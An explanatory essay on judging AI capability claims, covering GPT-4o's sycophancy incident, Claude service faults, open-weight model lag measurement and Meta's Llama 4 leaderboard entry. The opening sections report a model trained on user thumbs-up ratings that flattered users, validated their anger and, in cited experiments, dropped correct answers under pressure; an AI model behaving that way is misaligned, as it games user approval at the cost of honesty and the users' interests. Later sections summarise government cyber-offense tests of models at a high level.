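In April 2025 users complained that ChatGPT had started to flatter them after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the product's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday in response to the problem and began to restore the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

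The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI uses reward signals in reinforcement learning, after a model has learned from examples of good answers. The model writes answers to a prompt, several signals score them on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary signal that had limited flattery.

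An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the older signals give a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the older signals have weight 1 − w, the candid answer scores higher when 0.3(1 − w) > 0.5w, which means w must be below 0.375. Whenever two signals disagree in this way, there is a threshold for the weight on users' approval above which training favours the flattering answer.

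OpenAI's offline evaluations before the launch, which covered behaviour as well as skills such as mathematics and coding, looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it decided to rely on the results of the evaluations and the A/B test.

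The expert testers were right. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up was likely to do well whether it had become more helpful or merely more flattering. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1. The testers judged the answers by OpenAI's written rules for its models, which discourage flattery, and they paid attention to tone, which had changed.

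This episode does not show that impressions are generally more reliable than tests. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say in its account how often testers had similar misgivings about an update that turned out well. The testers had also noticed a change in the model's manner, and nobody had shown that it had become worse at mathematics or code.

### Can personality pass for intelligence?

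In March 2025, a month before the update, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, argued that a better personality can easily make a model feel smarter. In a passage Willison quoted on his blog, Ruthenis guessed that personality explained most of the affection for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He said he had also been fooled by summaries from OpenAI's Deep Research tool, which seemed dense and intelligent until he learned to recognise their weak content.

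The cleanest test would be to give the same weights different personalities and ask people how capable each one seems. Naveed and Fain (2026) came close in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They used system prompts to make four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly flattering one, a strongly flattering one, and one with no added instructions. All four scored between 53.0% and 54.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the unmodified one 59.6% and the strongly flattering one 8.7%.

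Yet people liked the objective version least. Naveed and Fain had 200 participants each discuss three policy questions with one version. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the unmodified version. The flattering versions did no better than the unmodified one, which already agreed with users most of the time. These results are only indirect evidence about Ruthenis's claim, since participants rated respect, satisfaction and trust rather than intelligence. The prompts also changed both tone and agreement, so either could have caused the difference.

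Other experiments did ask about competence:

- Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people replies to someone describing a conflict, ranging from critical to gushing. Perceived competence was higher for neutral or moderately supportive replies than for critical ones, and fell again when the replies became flattering.
- In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering model's answers 9% higher in quality and had more confidence in its capability.
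- *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports that the personality a chatbot expressed had a medium-sized effect on how competent it seemed.
- *Watching AI Think* (2026) found no such effect. Showing users a chatbot's emotionally supportive "thinking" raised its warmth rating from 4.01 to 4.71, but made no detectable difference to its competence rating.

An AI's personality can also hide poor advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was objectively worse.

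Votes on preference leaderboards appear to reflect both style and substance. When LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted the Chatbot Arena ranking for the length and formatting of answers, the order of the models changed. But *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary analysis of votes from the same leaderboard, found that perceived quality was strongly associated with benchmark performance and that voters' tastes differed mainly over style.

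Ruthenis is therefore right that a pleasant manner can make a model seem more competent, at least until people notice the flattery. His larger guess about Claude 3.5 Sonnet remains unproven, because none of these experiments compares the effect of a nicer personality with that of a real gain in ability. Users do care about personality for its own sake. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, enough of them protested that OpenAI brought the older model back. Personality is less likely to mislead people who give every new model the same difficult programming project, because they can check whether the program runs.

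### Claude and the faulty servers

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the reports to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. The company said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

| Fault | Models | Period in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
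| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, when the fix began | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Errors in choosing the next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 12 September | Not published |

The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in much longer texts. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong ones. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users for a whole session while others noticed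 nothing.

A wrong setting on one type of server corrupted the output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and code the model wrote might contain obvious syntax errors.

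The fault in choosing tokens was harder to find. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to pick out the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. Anthropic's engineers had unknowingly hidden the bug with an earlier workaround, which they removed in August because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. Even after that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

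Anthropic gave several reasons why its evaluations had missed these faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass a test. The evaluations were noisy, and Anthropic did not run them continuously on the live systems where the faults occurred. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

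The fault would have been hard to distinguish from noise in a benchmark score. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a fault in 0.8% of independent requests would have lowered the score by less than one point, and detecting a change that small on SWE-bench Verified takes dozens of runs. Averaging over all requests is a poor way to find a fault that ruins a few people's work. Those people could see it at once, but they could not know its cause. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic marked the matter as resolved on 17 September, about six weeks after the first fault.

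### Claude Code in 2026

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time mostly about Claude Code. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again named three causes, all in the product around the models.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking could make the program seem frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits. Users could raise the setting, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

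On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug made it do so at every later turn, so Claude kept working while it lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in resumed sessions and partly because two unrelated internal experiments hid it from staff. The company fixed it on 10 April.

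The last cause was a line in the system prompt, in use from 16 to 20 April, that told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, as a rule, no more than 100 in a final answer. Anthropic had tested the line for weeks with its usual evaluations and found no harm. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and found that this line lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

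Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints stemmed from real problems in the harness, not in the models. InfoQ (2026) reported that some commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News doubted the stated motive, and one suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to cut its own costs. The company's account doesn't resolve the question of motive, but it does show that Anthropic deliberately traded quality for speed when it lowered the default effort, so users who felt the product had become less intelligent were right about the setting they were using.

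### Weaker model or worse service?

A complaint is evidence about a model's capability only if the failure persists when the same weights run properly, with a good prompt, enough reasoning effort and several attempts. If a different setting, prompt or server removes the failure, the complaint is about the service. By this test, all the Claude complaints with a known cause were about the service. Complaints about a router that sends hard questions to a weak model, as GPT-5's did on its first day, would also be about the service.

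GPT-4 and GPT-4o are less clear-cut, because OpenAI had changed the models themselves through further training. Such training can damage an ability, so it was reasonable for users to suspect that it had. But the GPT-4 results mostly reflect a changed default answer, ignored instructions and extra formatting, and GPT-4o users objected to the model's manner. A model's manner can still reduce its accuracy. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, a flattering system prompt made a model abandon most of its correct answers under pressure, without any change to its weights.

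Outsiders can sometimes separate the two explanations by running the same task elsewhere. In the spring of 2026, a Claude Code user could have sent the task directly to Anthropic's API, which the three product changes did not affect. In August 2025 that check would not have worked, because the faulty servers also handled API requests. Google's cloud service offered a better comparison, since the routing fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests there.

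Users who make complaints of this kind also report an earlier success. If a user describes in detail how a model solved a problem in March and failed at it in June, the March success is good evidence that the model had the ability, provided the user checked the answer and it was not a lucky guess. The June failure is much weaker evidence that the model has lost the ability.

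## DeepSeek-R1 and later open-weight models: how far behind the frontier

When a developer updates a closed product, outsiders often can't rerun the old version, which is one reason the disputes over GPT-4 and Claude were hard to settle. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and test it again. For a long time, open-weight models were clearly weaker than the best closed ones. That seemed to change on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose published scores were close to those of OpenAI's o1. A week later, the chip maker NVIDIA lost about $593 billion in market value in one day.

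### R1's scores and the $5.6 million figure

R1 is a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek trained it largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and rewarded correct results. Models trained this way learn to break a problem into steps and to go back when an approach fails. OpenAI had introduced such models with o1-preview in September 2024 and released the full o1 that December.

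In its paper on R1, DeepSeek compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had reported for o1. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later ran R1 on some of the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | R1 (DeepSeek's run) | o1 (OpenAI's figure) | R1 (CAISI's run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% | – |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% | 72.6% |
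| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 49.2% | 48.9% | 25.4% |

CAISI nearly reproduced DeepSeek's reported science score, but its score on SWE-bench Verified was only about half of DeepSeek's. The harness probably explains most of this difference. CAISI (2026) notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', likely because of the system prompt, the harness and the limit on how much text a model may process. CAISI did not run o1, so we can't tell from its results whether R1 or o1 was better at programming.

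The cost of about $5.6 million that people quoted with R1 came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the general-purpose model it had released at Christmas 2024 and used as the base for R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of computing on NVIDIA H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. This covered the final training run of V3 and, as DeepSeek stated, excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that further training at $294,000.

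Many readers took the $5.6 million figure for the whole cost of creating R1 and compared it with the budgets of American companies. It is fairer to compare single training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 update of R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three months earlier and which has almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), took about eight times as many. DeepSeek therefore trained its model efficiently, but the $5.6 million did not cover the cost of building a frontier laboratory.

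Willison (2025), reviewing that year's language models, attributes the sell-off to investors' panic that AI might not be an American monopoly. When NVIDIA's shares fell, R1's scores had been public for a week and V3's cost for a month. The shares soon recovered and ended the year well above their level before R1. Share prices depend on guesses about future chip sales and about what other investors will do, so the fall is weak evidence about what R1 could do.

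### Moving the frontier, catching up and cutting the price

A strong open-weight release may support the claim that the frontier has advanced, that followers have caught up, or that an existing capability has become cheaper. These claims need different evidence, but people discussing R1 often treated them as one claim.

An open model moves the frontier only if it does something that no closed model could do before. R1 did not do so by DeepSeek's own figures, which showed OpenAI's o1 with similar scores, and OpenAI had already previewed o1's successor, o3.

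The claim that DeepSeek had caught up is stronger. If R1 matched the full o1, it did so less than seven weeks after OpenAI released that model. Independent results suggest a longer delay. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It describes R1, released four months after o1-preview, as the first really capable open reasoning model, but finds that R1 did not fully catch up. Four months was still a short delay compared with the more than a year that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took to match GPT-4 on the same benchmark.

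DeepSeek initially charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. These prices may not reflect the companies' costs, since they could include a large profit margin or a subsidy, but a customer whose task suited R1 could immediately save most of what they would have spent on o1.

Later comparisons show how much the relative cost of DeepSeek's models depends on which closed model they are compared with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. By April 2026 DeepSeek was more competitive on cost. CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

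The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much larger saving because it compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, an older and more expensive model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, on tasks that both always solved. The first closed model to reach a level of ability is rarely the cheapest one at that level months later. Showing that an open release has cut the price of a capability therefore requires a comparison with the cheapest closed model that can do the same work.

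### Lag as a horizontal distance

Open-weight lag measures how far followers are behind in time. Imagine a graph with the date along the bottom and the test score up the side. One line shows the best score that any closed model has reached so far. It stays flat between releases and jumps when a better model appears. A second line shows the same for open-weight models. The vertical distance between the lines is a difference in score, and the horizontal distance is the lag. For an open model released on date D with score S,

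lag = D − T(S),

where T(S) is the release date of the first closed model that scored at least S.

Suppose closed models score 40 in January, 50 in May and 60 in September, and an open model released in November scores 58. The first closed model to score at least 58 came out in September, so the lag is two months. On another test, the same closed models score 20, 35 and 50, and the open model scores 33. The May model was the first closed model to reach that score, so the lag on this test is six months. Both figures are correct, because the open model may be relatively good at one kind of task.

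Small errors in a score can also change the lag a great deal. On the first of these tests, an open model that scored 49 would be six months behind, while one that scored 51 would be only two months behind. Sampling error on a benchmark of 500 tasks is often about two points, so a lag estimated from a single benchmark can be wrong by months. The problem is worst on a saturated benchmark, where models released a year apart may differ by only a point.

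The lag in this formula is also backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the formula to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long open-weight developers would need to reach 60.

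The gap between open models and the frontier grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. According to HeadTopics' summary of his work, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the model was 64 days behind at its release. Both figures compare it with the same closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, but count to different dates. Raschka used one fixed version of the Artificial Analysis index throughout because the company sometimes changes the tests in it.

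### From two months to eight

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 8 points. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

These averages don't show how uncertain the lag is for individual models. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level with 153.5. Kimi's confidence interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, it would have been at least eight months behind, since GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025. At the top, it would have been level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because some errors shift all models' scores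 together and don't affect the lag.

In July 2026, AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a compiled program does. Someone with general technical training could typically solve 18 of the tasks, while 8 require an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

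AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older and was not the best closed model for cyber tasks even when it was new. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The number of completed steps also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for one step or because it lost track of a long plan.

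CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind, close to GPT-5. It used benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, it gave each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then fitted all these values to the results and converted the capabilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a given task, GPT-5.5's odds of success were therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, a model six months older.

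| Basis for the estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own benchmarks | about 2 months | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | – | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | about 7 months or more | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, all fields | about 8 months | 6 months |

For both models, the lag is shortest when measured by the developer's own figures. DeepSeek reported results for V4 Pro close to those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Z.ai claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8.

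CAISI may be biased in the other direction. It has a mandate to compare American models with their foreign rivals, and NIST published the 2025 results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that American AI "dominates". For the V4 evaluation, though, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which DeepSeek did well. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, as AISI did on its own short tasks.

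It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025, so the gap in its field had narrowed, but Epoch's average lag rose slightly between its two estimates. The tests and periods differ too much to combine the estimates into a trend.

### Do open models fall further behind on held-out tests?

Tuning for benchmarks and contamination can inflate the public scores of both open and closed models. The gap between them should be larger on held-out tests than on public ones only if the developers of open models tune more for the public tests or filter test questions out of their training data less carefully.

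CAISI's results for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 fit that pattern. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of five public science and mathematics benchmarks and trailed by one point on the fifth. It was 5 points behind on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI also used two tests with non-public questions, and V4 Pro trailed by more on both. On PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

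GLM-5.2's gap to GPT-5.5 similarly depended on the software test. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 led by 6 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on the held-out PortBench. Scores near the top of a benchmark are harder to raise, but this explains only part of the difference. Even when the models are compared by their odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5's were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench.

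These tests also differ in more than secrecy, since porting a whole tool is a longer and less familiar job than fixing one issue. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CAISI's collection of hacking challenges, which is public, though DeepSeek had not included it in its own report. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also fell behind on public hacking tasks. CAISI found that it scored 40.0% on Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, though it slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%.

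Open models also lagged further on an unusual visual test than on the ECI, trailing by about seven months on a benchmark of 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Open models therefore seem to fall further behind on held-out tests, but they also do so on long or unfamiliar tasks whose questions are public. To separate the effect of held-out questions from that of long or unfamiliar tasks, a tester would have to write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty as a public set and give both sets to open and closed models.

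### A laptop's pelican

Willison's pelican test had a similar problem with familiarity. Since October 2024, he has asked language models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle by writing SVG code, which a browser turns into shapes. He meant it as a joke but also thought it was a fair test, because pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw and the training data was unlikely to contain anything similar.

In April 2026 Willison ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that fits in a 20.9 GB file, on his laptop. It drew a better pelican riding a bicycle than Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle's frame wrong. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) took the result mainly as a sign that the test was no longer useful, and did not conclude that the smaller model was more capable.

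Broader tests support his reading. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba's hosted version of the previous Qwen model of the same size scored 144.9 on the ECI, while Opus 4.7 scored 156.2. One drawing from each model is also a very small sample.

The test had become well known by then. In February Google's Jeff Dean had posted an animation, made with Gemini 3.1 Pro, of a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing and an ostrich on roller skates. Willison said the labs might have been paying attention after all. When GLM-5.1 drew a good pelican but spoiled the animation, a reader suggested an opossum on an electric scooter instead. GLM-5.1 drew that very well and the other models Willison tried did not come close, so a changed prompt could still separate models when the familiar one no longer did.

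The Qwen drawing is better evidence about cost. A user could now get a good drawing of a pelican from a model running on a laptop, without paying for each request. The drawing is weak evidence about whether the same model could replace Opus 4.7 on a long programming job.

### Releases from July to December 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights later that month. The model was about three months behind the frontier on Raschka's index, but the British and American institutes found a much wider gap in offensive cyber skills when they jointly tested models on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never achieved the strongest result, an exploit that lets an attacker run any code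 on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which was a new level of ability for an open-weight developer, but it was still far less reliable than the frontier models.

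DeepSeek updated its smaller models several times, including with V4.1-Flash in early September and a new version on 17 October. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* describes the October release as a minor update with better benchmark scores and shorter answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in early November. According to HeadTopics, it was the best open-weight model on Raschka's index on 3 December, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind that day.

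Mozilla and Hugging Face both have reasons to present open models favourably, but their estimates of the lag are close to Epoch's average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, puts it at 2 to 5 months, with open models at a tenth of the cost.

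### What testers can do with the weights

Downloaded weights stay the same, while DeepSeek can change the model behind its hosted service. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that on 31 July the company released a new version under the name "deepseek-v4-flash" and told programmers to keep using that name to get it. People who relied on the hosted model could have the same doubts as GPT-4's users had in 2023, but anyone who had saved the earlier weights could run both versions on the same prompts.

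Testers can also check their own set-up. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers and first reproduced two of the scores that Z.ai had published. After that, a low score on another test was unlikely to come from a faulty installation. CAISI also avoided sending non-public questions to Z.ai, which might otherwise have used them in later training. When the institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, the model's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

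A model's scores can vary with the test set-up even when its weights are fixed. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. GLM-5.2 also scored 21.4% on the Chrome vulnerabilities in CAISI's assessment of 8 July and 24% in the joint test published two weeks later. The benchmark and the model had the same names in both, so the difference is probably due to chance or a change in the set-up.

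The weights also don't include the training data. Willison noted at the end of 2025 that none of the Chinese laboratories had released their full training data or training code. Outsiders can look for memorised test questions, as they did with Baidu's ERNIE, but they can't search the data itself.

The same access lets people who want to misuse a model remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them. AISI points out that a developer can't withdraw weights once others have copied them. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a framework that sets conditions for future releases and restricts when it will open the weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). If DeepSeek keeps its strongest models closed under these rules, outside testers will have to reach them through its servers and trust that the version stays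 the same.

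## Llama 4: a leaderboard score for a model that was not released

Outsiders can use open weights to check a published score only if those weights produced it. In early April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and previewed a third, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was still training. Meta's best-known result for Maverick came from a version that nobody outside the company could download.

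Maverick has 402 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them for each token, so it needs little compute for its size. In a launch message that Willison reproduced, Meta claimed Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks and did about as well as DeepSeek's new V3 at reasoning and coding. Meta also said an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, the preference leaderboard previously called Chatbot Arena. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o.

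Users soon noticed that the Maverick they could download differed from the one on the leaderboard. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reported that the two behaved very differently, even with Meta's recommended system prompt, and criticised Meta for withholding the model behind its main result. Meta had partly disclosed the difference, since its announcement and the name of the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", both called the model experimental. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, but that readers had no indication that the result did not apply to the freely available one.

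On 8 April LMArena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons and added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard. Four days later The Decoder (2025) reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, described the experimental entry as a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena".

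As with Stable Diffusion 3, the published result came from a different model than the one people could download. If the released model had earned second place, it would have suggested that open-weight models were barely behind closed ones. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* treated the ranking as a sign of the growing power of open weights, even though Meta had not released the weights of the model that earned it.

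### What the released model could do

The fall from 2nd to 32nd looks worse than it was, because many models on the leaderboard had similar scores. The downloadable Maverick was competent and cheap by other measures. According to The Decoder, it scored 49 on an index of seven tests by Artificial Analysis, compared with 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek V3, and cost far less to use than GPT-4o. But it did badly on long texts. Fiction.live tests whether models can keep track of what changes in a story and what each character knows. With 120,000 tokens of text, Maverick scored 28.1%, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Meta advertised that Maverick could take in a million tokens.

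Some of the early disappointment may have come from faulty set-ups. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said the companies hosting the models would need several days to get them running properly. Artificial Analysis also changed its scoring to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". This raised Scout's index score from 36 to 43, but Maverick's only from 49 to 50.

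Al-Dahle also denied a rumour that Meta had trained the models on test sets, calling it "simply not true and we would never do that". The LMArena score is little help in judging the rumour, because voters write their own prompts. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was openly critical of Meta by then, but his account fits what the company had disclosed about LMArena. The account does not confirm the rumour, since a developer can pick a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the questions.

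### How votes become a score

Voters on LMArena write their own prompts and can also declare a tie between the two answers. A model's share of wins would be an unfair measure, because some models face stronger opponents than others. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports. It gives every model a strength β and assumes that

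P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A)).

The software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. CAISI's formula for combining benchmarks has the same form, with a task in place of the opponent. LMArena converts each strength into a score R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β, so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

If A leads by 50 points, the exponent is −50/400 = −0.125, and A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 0.75), or about 57%. A 100-point lead raises it to 64%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. Meta called its score an "ELO" after the chess rating that uses this scale, though LMArena had switched from Elo to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023.

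*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) notes that people publicly celebrate leads of only 5 to 20 points. A model with such a lead wins between 51% and 53% of votes against the lower-scoring model.

The formula gives each model a single strength, regardless of who votes. Bansal and Maini tested how much the judge matters by training two copies of a Mistral model, one on answers from GPT-4o and the other on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both copies answered the same 805 prompts. They were 7 points apart when GPT-4o was the judge, but the copy trained on Claude's answers led by 81 points when Claude was the judge. These judges were language models, but a change in the mix of human voters could also shift a ranking even if the models stayed the same.

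### Long answers and emojis

The Decoder reported that in the comparisons LMArena published, the experimental Maverick consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, often with emoticons. In an extreme example from Surge AI, the model responded to "what time is it?" with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but did not answer the question.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar style in one of the unreleased models that Meta was testing on LMArena. The researchers asked anonymous models who they were and, in one version of the prompt, told them to give only their name and who had trained them. Most of Meta's models replied with a few words, such as "Llama, trained by Meta." One that appeared as "spider" began with "Very direct and refreshing!" and continued for about 90 words, comparing the people who trained it to teachers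 and inviting more questions. It also gave two different explanations of what the letters in "LLaMA" stand for. The researchers did not establish whether spider was the model that later scored 1417.

LMArena's adjustment for style adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A − γs)).

Here s is the difference in style between the two answers, for example in length, and γ is the strength of voters' preference for that style. In practice, each feature of style has its own term. The software estimates γ and the strengths β together from the votes, so β measures how well a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

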